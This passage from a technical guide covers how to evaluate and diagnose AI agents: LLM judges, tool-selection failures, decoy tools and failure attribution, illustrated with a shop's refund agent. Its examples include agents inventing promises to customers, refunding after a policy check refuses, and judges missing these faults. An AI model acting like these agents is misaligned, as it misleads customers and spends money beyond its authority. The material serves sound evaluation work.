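The same model did much better when given every step and told to check each one against the procedure. It flagged all 200 runs with hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

To separate the effect of the input from that of the instruction, Mohammadi tested all four combinations. The table gives Δ for the hidden faults:

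| What the judge saw | Instruction to judge the reply | Instruction to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped when the judge could not see the steps. With the steps and the general instruction, it caught all 100 runs with a missing eligibility check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 wrong lookups. It needed the more specific instruction to catch the rest.

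The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the final reply. It flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appeared in no tool result. The judge checked all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts from the same model tripled the cost and did not help, because the verdicts mostly missed the same promises.

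A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but it also flagged every correct run.

The perfect result on hidden faults is unlikely to hold for real mistakes. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B run the refund desk for 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The study used only two small models from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

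### Judging tool calls without a reference

Verma and colleagues tested whether judges can assess a proposed sequence of tool calls without seeing the correct one. Each of their 3,808 synthetic records contains a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. They rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty, making it vaguer but keeping the same reference sequence. Five models proposed calls, and six judges scored the calls with and without the reference.

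The judges scored four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1, and code had also scored each of them. Alignment is 100% minus the average difference between the two sets of scores. It fell as the requests became harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast without the reference. The researchers report that alignment on hard requests without a reference was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, whatever their size.

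That range is too narrow for some of the models being judged. The full results run from 69% for the weakest model's calls to almost 85% for Llama 3.3 70B's. But for any one model, the six judges' results were within about four points of each other.

These scores look much less impressive next to a simple baseline. If a judge gave full marks to everything, its alignment would equal the average score that the code gave the model's calls:

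| Model that proposed the calls | Six judges, hard requests, no reference | Full marks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |

The last column is approximate, because the published averages weight the types of task differently. Even so, the judges of Llama 3.3 70B did no better than a program that approves everything, and those of Qwen3 32B did only slightly better.

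The prompt caused part of this by making full marks the default when there was no reference. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by a point or less for the first three models in the table, and by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the last two.

A reference improved the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. When the researchers gave Gemini a reference from a different task, its alignment on hard requests was the same as with the correct one. Gemini's judgments therefore seem to have depended more on the presence of a reference than on its content. In one example, an agent used a value that no earlier call had calculated. Gemini detected this without the reference, but gave the sequence full marks with it.

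Other changes to the judge had mixed effects. Turning reasoning on or off in QwQ-32B changed alignment by at most 0.3 points, and changing the temperature shifted it by at most 0.6 points in the two combinations of judge and agent model tested. In one combination, a structured rubric with a separate score for each quality did 4.8 to 6.5 points better than a free-form prompt. In another, it did 3.9 points better on easy requests but 0.8 points worse on hard ones. Because the results varied, it makes sense for a team to test a structured rubric on its own runs before relying on it.

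### Input, rubric and ability

A judge can miss a fault because its input lacks the evidence, because its rubric doesn't cover the fault, or because the model fails to recognize the fault from the evidence. A larger model helps only with the last. In Mohammadi's test, the judge that saw only the reply had no evidence of the hidden faults. In the coffee study, the judge had no place to record a cart error, and recording one would not have affected the gate's result anyway. In Im's study, gpt-4.1-mini had the tool calls and the policy in its input and still passed forbidden cancellations, so the main problem was probably the model's ability.

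Missing evidence can cause false alarms as well. One of Im's safeguards required a model's approval before each write, but gave the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order status began at character 950 of a tool result. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the safeguard then blocked the change. Before replacing a judge, a team should read the exact text the judge received for several of its wrong verdicts.

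### Repairs that have been tested

The best-supported fix is to have the judge examine what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's account. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Sauron that searches both the final state and the trace. A separate step compares each claim with its source before the claim can support a verdict.

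The LLM judge Sauron was tested on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A judge that saw only the agent's response scored 0.65, and the strongest rival, which read the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92. Most of Sauron's gain over the response-only judge therefore seems to come from inspecting the result of the agent's work, and a smaller part from Sauron's other features.

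Sauron also flagged 97% of runs with planted faults and 2% of their clean counterparts, a paired discrimination of about 0.95. Two rival judges did worse than Sauron even when they received the full trace. Sauron cost about $3 per run for an average of 26 criteria, compared with $0.76 for the response-only judge. A few rules would be far cheaper for a shop with simple refunds.

Giving a judge more evidence in a single prompt does not always help. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared judges of harmful actions. Reframing the task changed the verdicts of a judge that read the trajectory, but not those of one that inspected only the final state. A judge with access to both gathered less evidence and missed more harm than the state-only judge. Sauron does well with both sources, perhaps because it has to check each claim at its source. A team without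 such a system may do better with two separate judges, one for the final state and one for the steps.

Another fix is to have a model write rule-based checks that can run without a judge. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a check from a task description and the starting environment, without a reference solution. On τ²-bench, the checks compare the database before and after the run, and use the conversation only for what the database cannot show. The checks' verdicts agreed with the official ones with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents.

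The researchers had used the same tasks to develop the system, and each description included its author's explanation of what the task was testing. On two sets of computing tasks not used in development, kappa was only 0.47 and 0.55. The generated checks mostly erred by rejecting correct work, so a person should read the runs that the checks fail before anyone changes the agent.

None of these studies tested a separate judge for invented promises like those in Mohammadi's experiment. The support criterion in the shop's rubric is a reasonable attempt to catch them. The shop can test it by adding false promises to correct emails and comparing the verdicts on each email with and without the promise. The promises need to vary in wording, since a judge that flags one invented voucher may miss all the others.

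## Locating tool-selection failures in a trace

A rule-based check can show that the agent skipped `check_policy`, but not why. Each possible cause needs a different fix, so someone has to identify the kind of failure and what was in the model's context at the time.

### Kinds of tool failure

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) divides wrong tool choices into tools that don't exist, tools with a similar function to the right one, and unrelated tools. A trace can show four other failures. In the examples below, the shop has added a fifth tool, `issue_store_credit`.

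| Failure | Example | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that does not exist | The agent requests `refund_order` | The name is not in the tool definitions |
| Similar but wrong tool | It calls `issue_store_credit` for a customer who wants the money back | The tool's description does not fit the request |
| Unrelated tool | It calls `send_email` when it needs the delivery date | The tool cannot return that fact |
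| Needed tool not called | It refunds the lamp without calling `check_policy` | The messages before the refund contain no such call |
| Wrong arguments | It refunds $400 for a $40 lamp | The amount differs from the order record |
| Useless repeat | It calls `get_order` three times for order 1042 | The arguments and results are identical |
| Misread result | It counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date | Its next message or call contradicts the order record |

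A second `get_order` call or a wrong amount needs a closer look, because the call is sensible if the first one timed out, and the amount may come from a misread order record.

Calls to non-existent tools are mainly a problem with small models. Lee and colleagues had each model suggest 32 names for a tool based on its description, then renamed the tool to the suggestion that most resembled the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, this cut calls to non-existent tools by 80% on a test of tool selection. The benefit was much smaller in full customer-service conversations from τ-bench, where these errors fell from 115 to 98 and the success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

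### Reading the trace in order

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, separate three questions: whether the system showed the model the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the call worked. To explain a wrong choice, a reader also needs to know what the model could tell about the tool and what it did with the result. Starting from the first model call, the reader can ask five questions wherever the agent should have used a tool:

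1. **Did the model have the right tool?** The tool definitions on the `chat` span answer this, if the team recorded them.
2. **Did the description explain when to use it?** Someone who knows nothing else about the shop should be able to tell this tool from the others.
3. **Did the model have the inputs?** Every required argument should appear in something the model had already read, or follow from it.
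4. **Did the call succeed?** The reader should check the result as well as the error type.
5. **Did the agent use the result correctly?** Its next message or call should agree with what the tool returned.

In the refund run, the model call to examine is the second one, from 1.7 to 3.2 seconds. The model had just read the order record, and it requested `issue_refund` when it should have requested `check_policy`. The table gives a finding that would make each answer "no":

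| Question | Possible finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have `check_policy`? | The tool definitions leave it out | Correct the configuration |
| Did the description explain when to use it? | It says only "Returns policy information" | Say that the tool decides whether the shop may refund an order, and that the agent must call it before `issue_refund` |
| Did the model have the inputs? | The tool requires a product category that `get_order` does not return | Add the category to the order record, or let `check_policy` look it up |
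| Did the call succeed? | In another run, the check timed out and the agent paid anyway | Fix the timeout, and tell the agent not to refund without an answer |
| Did the agent use the result correctly? | In another run, the check returned "not eligible: 60 days" and the agent paid anyway | Return a plain "refund not allowed" first, with the reason after it |

The last two questions apply to `get_order` but not to `check_policy`, which the agent never called in the original run. The `get_order` call succeeded, and the agent may have seen from the delivery date that the lamp was within the limit and treated the policy check as unnecessary.

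If the first three answers are "yes", the likely causes are the instructions and the model. The shop can make the instruction more prominent or try another model. A more dependable fix is to make `issue_refund` pay only if the shop's software has recorded a successful policy check for that order. The model could still skip the check, but the refund would then fail.

The reader's explanation is a guess until someone tests it. The shop should change one thing, such as the description, and run the case many times with the old and new versions, because runs vary. If a run contains several errors, finding the one that made it fail takes further work.

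### Planting decoy tools

A team can also provoke wrong tool choices deliberately. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted decoys among 12 working tools for weather, maths, files, search and databases. Each decoy was a copy of a real tool with one property changed, so a call to it would suggest what the model had overlooked.

They tested eight models on 120 tasks with no decoys, with the decoys chosen for each task, and with all six kinds. They repeated each combination three times, for 8,640 runs. The percentages below come from the second condition and give the share of tasks on which a model called a decoy of that kind when one was present:

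| Decoy | What is wrong with it | A run in which it worked | Average of six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | The description exaggerates its powers | Claude Opus 4.8 chose `advanced_news_search` for news of a company's earnings | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It needs a login that the description does not mention | GPT-4.1 chose `private_read_file` to read a local file | 9.4% | 20.9% |
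| Granularity trap | It handles only one fixed case | Claude Opus 4.8 chose `get_forecast_mumbai` over the general forecast tool | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | It is a reworded copy that returns old stored data | GPT-4.1 chose `find_online` for the latest exchange rate | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | It is an outdated version | Llama 3.1 8B chose `news_search_2023` for the latest news | 0.9% | 25.5% |
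| Parameter trap | It requires a key that the agent does not have | Llama 3.1 8B chose `get_weather_v2` for the weather in Delhi | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The study's overall measure, susceptibility, is the share of a run's tool calls that went to decoys, averaged over runs. It ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The capability mirage was the only decoy that several of the stronger models still called often. GPT-4.1 called it on 57.9% of the tasks that included it, but Opus rarely did. Stronger models have come out since, so current rates may be lower.

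Calling a decoy is not always a mistake. If a tool's description promises better results, choosing that tool is reasonable, and whoever wrote the description is at fault. A Mumbai forecast from a Mumbai-only tool may also be what the user wanted. Choosing the parameter trap or the temporal decoy is better evidence of poor reasoning, because the model can detect the problem before making the call.

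Anand and Chattaraj conclude that a cheaper model can be safer than a more capable one from the same company. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a susceptibility of 0.041 against 0.049 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Their finding that recovery matters has stronger support. Runs in which the agent called a decoy succeeded 52% of the time if it then switched to a correct tool, and 16% of the time if it did not.

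In early trials, the tools returned obvious placeholders. The stronger models detected that the results were fake and stopped instead of inventing an answer. They made fewer calls and so had fewer chances to choose a decoy, which lowered both their susceptibility and their success rate. Placeholder outputs can therefore make a strong model look more careful and less capable than it is. The researchers switched to plausible search results, file contents and database records before the main experiment.

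For the shop, a useful decoy would be `check_policy_2024`, described as returning the rules for 2024. If the agent calls it for a current order, the developers know it didn't take the date into account. They should use the same decoys for every version of the agent, because the mix of decoys affects the result. When all six kinds were present, GPT-4.1 called the capability mirage half as often, while the overall susceptibility of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.291 to 0.715.

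### How many tools the model sees

The model usually receives every tool definition with every call. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, and mentions other setups above 134,000. At the invented price of $2 per million input tokens, those 55,000 tokens would cost $0.11 per model call without caching. Over the refund run's four model calls, the definitions would cost $0.44, while the whole run cost $0.0326 with the shop's own tools.

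The same paper calculates that once a model sees all 58 tools, even a perfect selector does no better than chance at including a suitable tool, because the full list always contains one. This does not mean that a model chooses at random from a long list.

The evidence on whether extra tools cause wrong choices is mixed. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into about 12,000 small tools. They gave models the correct tools for a problem, then added five distractors from the same area of mathematics, then left only the distractors:

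| Model | Accuracy with correct tools only | With five distractors added | With distractors only | Problems on which it called a tool, with both kinds present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 18.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 75.6% |

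Distractors barely affected the three strongest models, but GPT-5 and Gemini solved most of the problems without any tool, so we can learn little from their results about how they choose between tools. Claude's result is more informative. On the problems where it called a tool, its accuracy was 97.9% without distractors and 96.5% with them. Even so, a model can do mathematics without a tool, but the shop's agent has to choose the right tool to find out when a lamp arrived.

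In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis and colleagues tested the choice more directly. They pooled 370 functions, ranked them against each request with a keyword search, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one from the top of the list. One method always showed the model five tools. The other used a small trained program to decide where to cut the list, and showed 2.2 on average.

| | Always five tools | Variable list |
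|---|---|---|
| The list contained the right tool | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Claude chose it when it was there | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude chose the right tool, over all requests | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The researchers conclude that shorter lists help the model choose. The difference was largest on requests where the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth, though there were only 23 of these. Claude chose the right tool 60.9% of the time from five tools, and 76.8% of the time from the variable list when that list contained it. But the variable list contained it on only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude got about 48% of them right overall, against 60.9% with five tools.

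Some of the picks counted as errors may still have given the right answer, because the pool contained near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the test accepted only one function for each request.

For an agent with only a few tools, shortening the list is probably not worth the risk of removing the right one. A company with hundreds of tools needs a shortlist to control costs. It should record that shortlist in the trace, or nobody can answer the first question of the reading procedure.

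### Flaws in tool descriptions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets a developer publish a tool once for use by many different agents:

1. The developer runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools.
2. A client inside the agent's application gets each tool's name, description and argument format from the server, and passes them to the model with the user's request.
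3. When the model requests a tool, the client forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

The model isn't given the tool's code, so its choice depends on the tool's name, description and argument format. Anyone can publish a server, and the protocol sets few rules for what a description must contain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers and used GPT-4o mini to compare descriptions with the code behind them. They found 18 kinds of flaw, including these:

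| Flaw | Cases found | What could go wrong in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 | Two servers both offer `get_order` |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 | `check_policy` "handles policies" |
| Wrong meaning for an argument | 3,449 | The description calls the refund amount dollars, but the code expects cents |
| No description of the returned value | 3,093 | The agent cannot tell whether "true" means "allowed" or "checked" |
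| No statement of when to use the tool | 2,972 | Nothing says that the policy check comes before the refund |
| Missing side effects | 773 | `issue_refund` also emails the customer, so the agent's own email is a duplicate |

The counts are rough because they depend on the judgements of a small, old model. A repeated name is also harmless until an application connects to two servers that both use it.

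The researchers then tested whether descriptions change the model's choice. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so that GPT-4o mini had to choose by description. When a description clearly stated what a tool did, the model picked that tool for 17.8% of requests, up from 6.2%. Among equivalent servers, the one with a good description was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These results show that descriptions strongly influence the choice. They don't show how many failures a better description would prevent, because all the competing tools worked equally well and choosing a different one was not an error.

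The shop can find that out by testing its own tool descriptions. It needs at least one test case where `issue_refund` is the right tool and at least one where `issue_store_credit` is. Each tool's description should also include when to use the other.

### TRAIL's labelled errors

Reading traces by hand is slow, so teams would like a model to do it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can find errors, using 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format in which people labelled 841 errors. Most of the traces come from a group of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the rest come from a single agent repairing software from SWE-bench. The researchers gave the programming agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

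For each error, annotators recorded the span, category, evidence and severity. The categories fall under reasoning, planning or system execution. Several correspond to the tool failures in the shop, including wrong tool selection, misread tool output and repeated calls. In one trace, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the task. The annotators labelled this a tool-selection error, although "needed tool not called" would fit just as well.

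A trace took about two hours to label and verify. Reviewers rechecked 63 traces and changed the labels on 5–6% of the spans.

The models of the time did poorly. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces for naming both the right span and the right category. Tool-selection errors were among the hardest to identify. Most models had F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.08 for them, although OpenAI's o3 reached 0.53.

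The task was hard partly because the traces were long. The programming traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them. The shop's refund run is far shorter, so these scores probably understate how well a model would do on it.

### Judging one span at a time

A program can avoid the problem of length by splitting the trace. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, published in May, describe a system that does this:

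1. A judge examines each model call separately, checking whether it followed instructions and reasoned soundly.
2. A judge examines each tool call separately, checking whether it did what it was supposed to do.
3. Other judges look at the agent's work as a whole for missing information, repeated calls and departures from the plan.
4. The program combines the verdicts. By default, one failed span makes every span above it fail too.

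The researchers compared their system with a single request that gave GPT-5.4 the entire trace. Their own system also used GPT-5.4 for its judges:

| Measure on TRAIL | Research traces: whole trace | Research traces: span by span | Programming traces: whole trace | Programming traces: span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization accuracy | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Category F1 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
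| Joint accuracy | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, not the model's ability, limits these judges. The gap is large enough that splitting long traces very likely helps, but the figures need careful interpretation.

Localization accuracy here is the share of spans flagged by the judge that people had also labelled as errors. It ignores errors the judge missed. If a trace has eight faulty spans and the judge flags one of them and nothing else, its localization accuracy is 100%. Category F1 falls when a judge misses errors, but it ignores where the errors are. The two methods are much closer on category F1.

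By TRAIL's counts, 39% of the spans in the research traces and 19% of those in the programming traces contain a labelled error, so a program that flagged every span would have a localization accuracy of 0.39 and 0.19. The whole-trace judge did worse, at 0.29 and 0.07, probably because it often gave the wrong identifier for the span it had picked. The identifiers are long strings of letters and digits, which it had to copy out of a very large file. The span-by-span program doesn't have to copy them, because it judges one span at a time. Numbering the spans 1, 2, 3 and so on for the whole-trace judge would make the comparison fairer.

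The two methods also reported categories differently. The whole-trace judge chose from TRAIL's list of categories. The span-by-span system used its own measures, and another model then mapped the results to TRAIL's categories. Any wrong or luckily correct mappings affect the category and joint scores, but should not affect the localization score.

The researchers work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also give convincing examples of problems with TRAIL's labels. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments, and annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. In another trace, annotators marked a second search as wasteful repetition, although the agent had sensibly simplified its query after the first search failed. Such inconsistency limits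 how well any judge can score on TRAIL and makes a localization accuracy above 0.8 somewhat surprising.

Judging each span separately can miss the shop's main problem, because a skipped call has no span. The `issue_refund` span looks fine on its own because the tool paid the right amount for the right order. A judge could catch the fault in the second `chat` span, where the model requested the refund, but only if that span contains the instruction to check the policy first. In one research trace, the span judges found a malformed call and an invented answer, but only the judges that read the whole run found the poor search and the repeated calls.

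The rule for combining verdicts is also too strict for deciding whether a run passed. People gave 44 of the TRAIL traces that contained labelled errors an overall score of at least 3.5 out of 5. One trace with a perfect score had a single fault, a missing formatting tag.

This system would produce about 26 verdicts on the refund run, not counting simple measurements such as latency. That is a lot for eight spans that fit easily into one request. Mohammadi's step-checking judge read whole runs of a similar kind and caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged. For short traces like the shop's, a sensible first choice is one request that numbers the steps and tells the judge to check each one. Splitting the trace becomes more worthwhile when runs reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

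## Finding the step that made a run fail

A failed run often contains several errors, and correcting most of them would not have made the run succeed. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have done so. Researchers call the search for this step failure attribution.

### One mistake and its consequences

Suppose a customer writes to the shop: "I love the rug (order 1043), but the lamp (order 1042) doesn't suit the room. Can I have my money back for it?" Both items arrived nine days ago. The agent looks up the wrong order and carries on:

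| Step | Action | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` for 1043 | This is the rug |
| 2 | `check_policy` for 1043 | The check covers the wrong item |
| 3 | `issue_refund` of $90 on 1043 | The customer gets $90 for a rug they are keeping, and nothing for the $40 lamp |
| 4 | `send_email` | The email says the lamp cost $90, and misspells the customer's name |

Every step contains an error, but nearly all of these errors follow from step 1 and would be reasonable if the customer had asked about the rug. The misspelt name is a separate error, and correcting it would not fix the refund. A judge that looks for the worst step may well choose step 3, which moves the money. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls it "downstream contamination" when later steps look worse than the original mistake because they build on it.

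*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a decisive error. An error at step *t* is decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, keeping everything before it the same and letting the later steps adapt. Several steps can qualify. At step 3, for example, the agent could still have looked up the lamp instead of paying for the rug. The definition therefore selects the earliest step that qualifies.

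The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction go well. A real agent might repeat the mistake, so a person reading the log can only estimate whether the correction would have worked.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work together. For each run, three experts marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. This took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels.

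The researchers then tested three ways of having a model do the same work:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

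The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it was also given the correct answer to the task. The first group of runs came from agent teams assembled by a program, and each run had at most 10 steps. The second group came from one hand-built system, and its runs had up to 130 steps.

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built system |
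|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both groups, with and without the correct answer, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused the failure. Reading the whole run at once helped the model identify the agent, but in the short runs this method was worse than chance at finding the step.

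The step-by-step method is less reliable in long runs because one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of good steps, it has a 23% chance of reaching step 30 (0.95 to the 29th power). Binary search can also choose the wrong half at the first division, because the visible consequences of an early mistake often appear in the second half.

These results are dated because GPT-4o is an old model, but one finding is still useful. All three methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made decisive errors most often, even though they were usually wrong about the step in a single run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues conclude that such methods work better for finding patterns across many failures than for explaining one.

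### Tracing an error back to its source

Later methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe one that works in four stages:

1. A model reads the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. It writes down what a good run should look like and what could go wrong. It then summarises the run at three levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
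2. A model labels how each suspicious step affects the later ones, and the program discards steps that could not have affected the result.
3. The program ranks the remaining steps and keeps three. For each, a model judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have saved the run.
4. A model compares the chosen step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on each side, and may change its answer.

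Four of the six labels in stage 2 would apply to the shop like this:

| Label | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The agent looks up the rug, then refunds the rug | Trace the blame back to the lookup |
| Error shift | The order record shows $90, but the agent refunds $900 | Keep the refund as a possible source of its own error |
| Correction | The agent notices the mix-up and looks up the lamp before paying | Discard the first lookup |
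| Dead end | The agent looks up a third order and never uses the result | Discard that lookup |

The step that made a run fail can be in the middle of a chain. *DeFA* (2026), which describes a similar method, gives an example from Who&When. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count. The method traces the chain 12 → 16 → 19 and identifies the comparison as the faulty step, as the human annotators did.

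At best, FALAT found the step that made the run fail in 46.0% of the Who&When runs from the generated teams and 29.1% of those from the hand-built system. CHIEF, an earlier method that Rafi and colleagues ran with the same models, reached 37.3% and 17.0%. FALAT's answer was within five steps of the human label in up to 53.4% of the longer runs, which could save a developer some reading.

The three-level summaries contributed more to the improvement than the dependency labels did. Removing the summaries lowered step accuracy by 10.3 points on the generated teams and 5.0 on the hand-built system, while removing the labels lowered it by 4.7 and 3.4. The hand-built system had only 58 runs, so 3.4 points is about two runs. FALAT has a model read the log and predict whether each correction it considers would have worked, but never carries the corrections out.

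### Shortcuts in attribution benchmarks

A method can score well on an attribution benchmark without identifying what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. The creators of Who&When Pro planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then letting the run continue.

Xu and Gao trained a simple text classifier that scored each step by its words, without comparing it with other steps. In the two agent systems that recorded the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of one and 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the error in 58.8% of the 311 runs.

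An agent may state its mistake so plainly that one step is enough to recognise it, so this does not prove that the labels are wrong. Judges that the researchers trained on the labels provide clearer evidence of a shortcut. In 310 of the 311 runs, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error because of how the benchmark's creators had restarted the agent. The trained judges scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, those judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while judges without this training lost at most 9. The trained judges had evidently learned to find the error by looking for where the reasoning stopped.

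Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a word classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The planted and natural errors came largely from different kinds of task, which could explain part of the difference. A team that tests an attribution method on planted errors should also include some real failures.

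The position of the labels can provide another shortcut. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected failed runs on τ-bench. In three groups of these runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up. An agent that stops without doing any damage has taken no step that made success impossible, so the researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end.

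They also looked for failures where replay could verify that, after a particular database change, the correct final state could no longer be reached. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) by Llama 3.1 8B had such a step. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The share of failures with such a step varies widely, and was 63% for GPT-4.1 in τ²-bench's retail domain and 87% in telecom.

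Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting from every score the accuracy of always guessing the best fixed position. On Who&When, that guess is right only 16% of the time for the generated teams and 12% for the hand-built system. FALAT scores well above that, at 46.0% and 29.1%, so its scores reflect information in the runs.

### Testing a correction by replay

A team can test a correction instead of predicting its effect. In counterfactual replay, the team restores a run to an earlier state, changes one action and lets the agent continue.

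Rerunning the whole task provides weaker evidence. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that a new run may succeed by taking a different route, even if the original fault remains.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to compare models that diagnose failures. Their test environment simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. For each failed run:

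1. A model reads the run and names one step and one replacement action. It cannot send the agent any instructions.
2. The program restores the environment to its state just before that step.
3. It carries out the replacement action, then lets the original agent continue alone. Code checks whether the final state is correct.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has five continuations.
5. It does the same with the agent's original action, for another five.

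The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates. Let *S* be the number of successful continuations, *k* the number of attempts with each action, *a* the original action at step *t*, and *a′* the replacement:

causal repair = *S*(*t*, *a′*)/*k* − *S*(*t*, *a*)/*k*

If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations with the replacement action and in 1 of 5 with its original action, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 percentage points.

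The subtraction matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

In one of their cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found its email missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed different corrections, including these:

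| Correction | Success with correction | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email differently at step 43 (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

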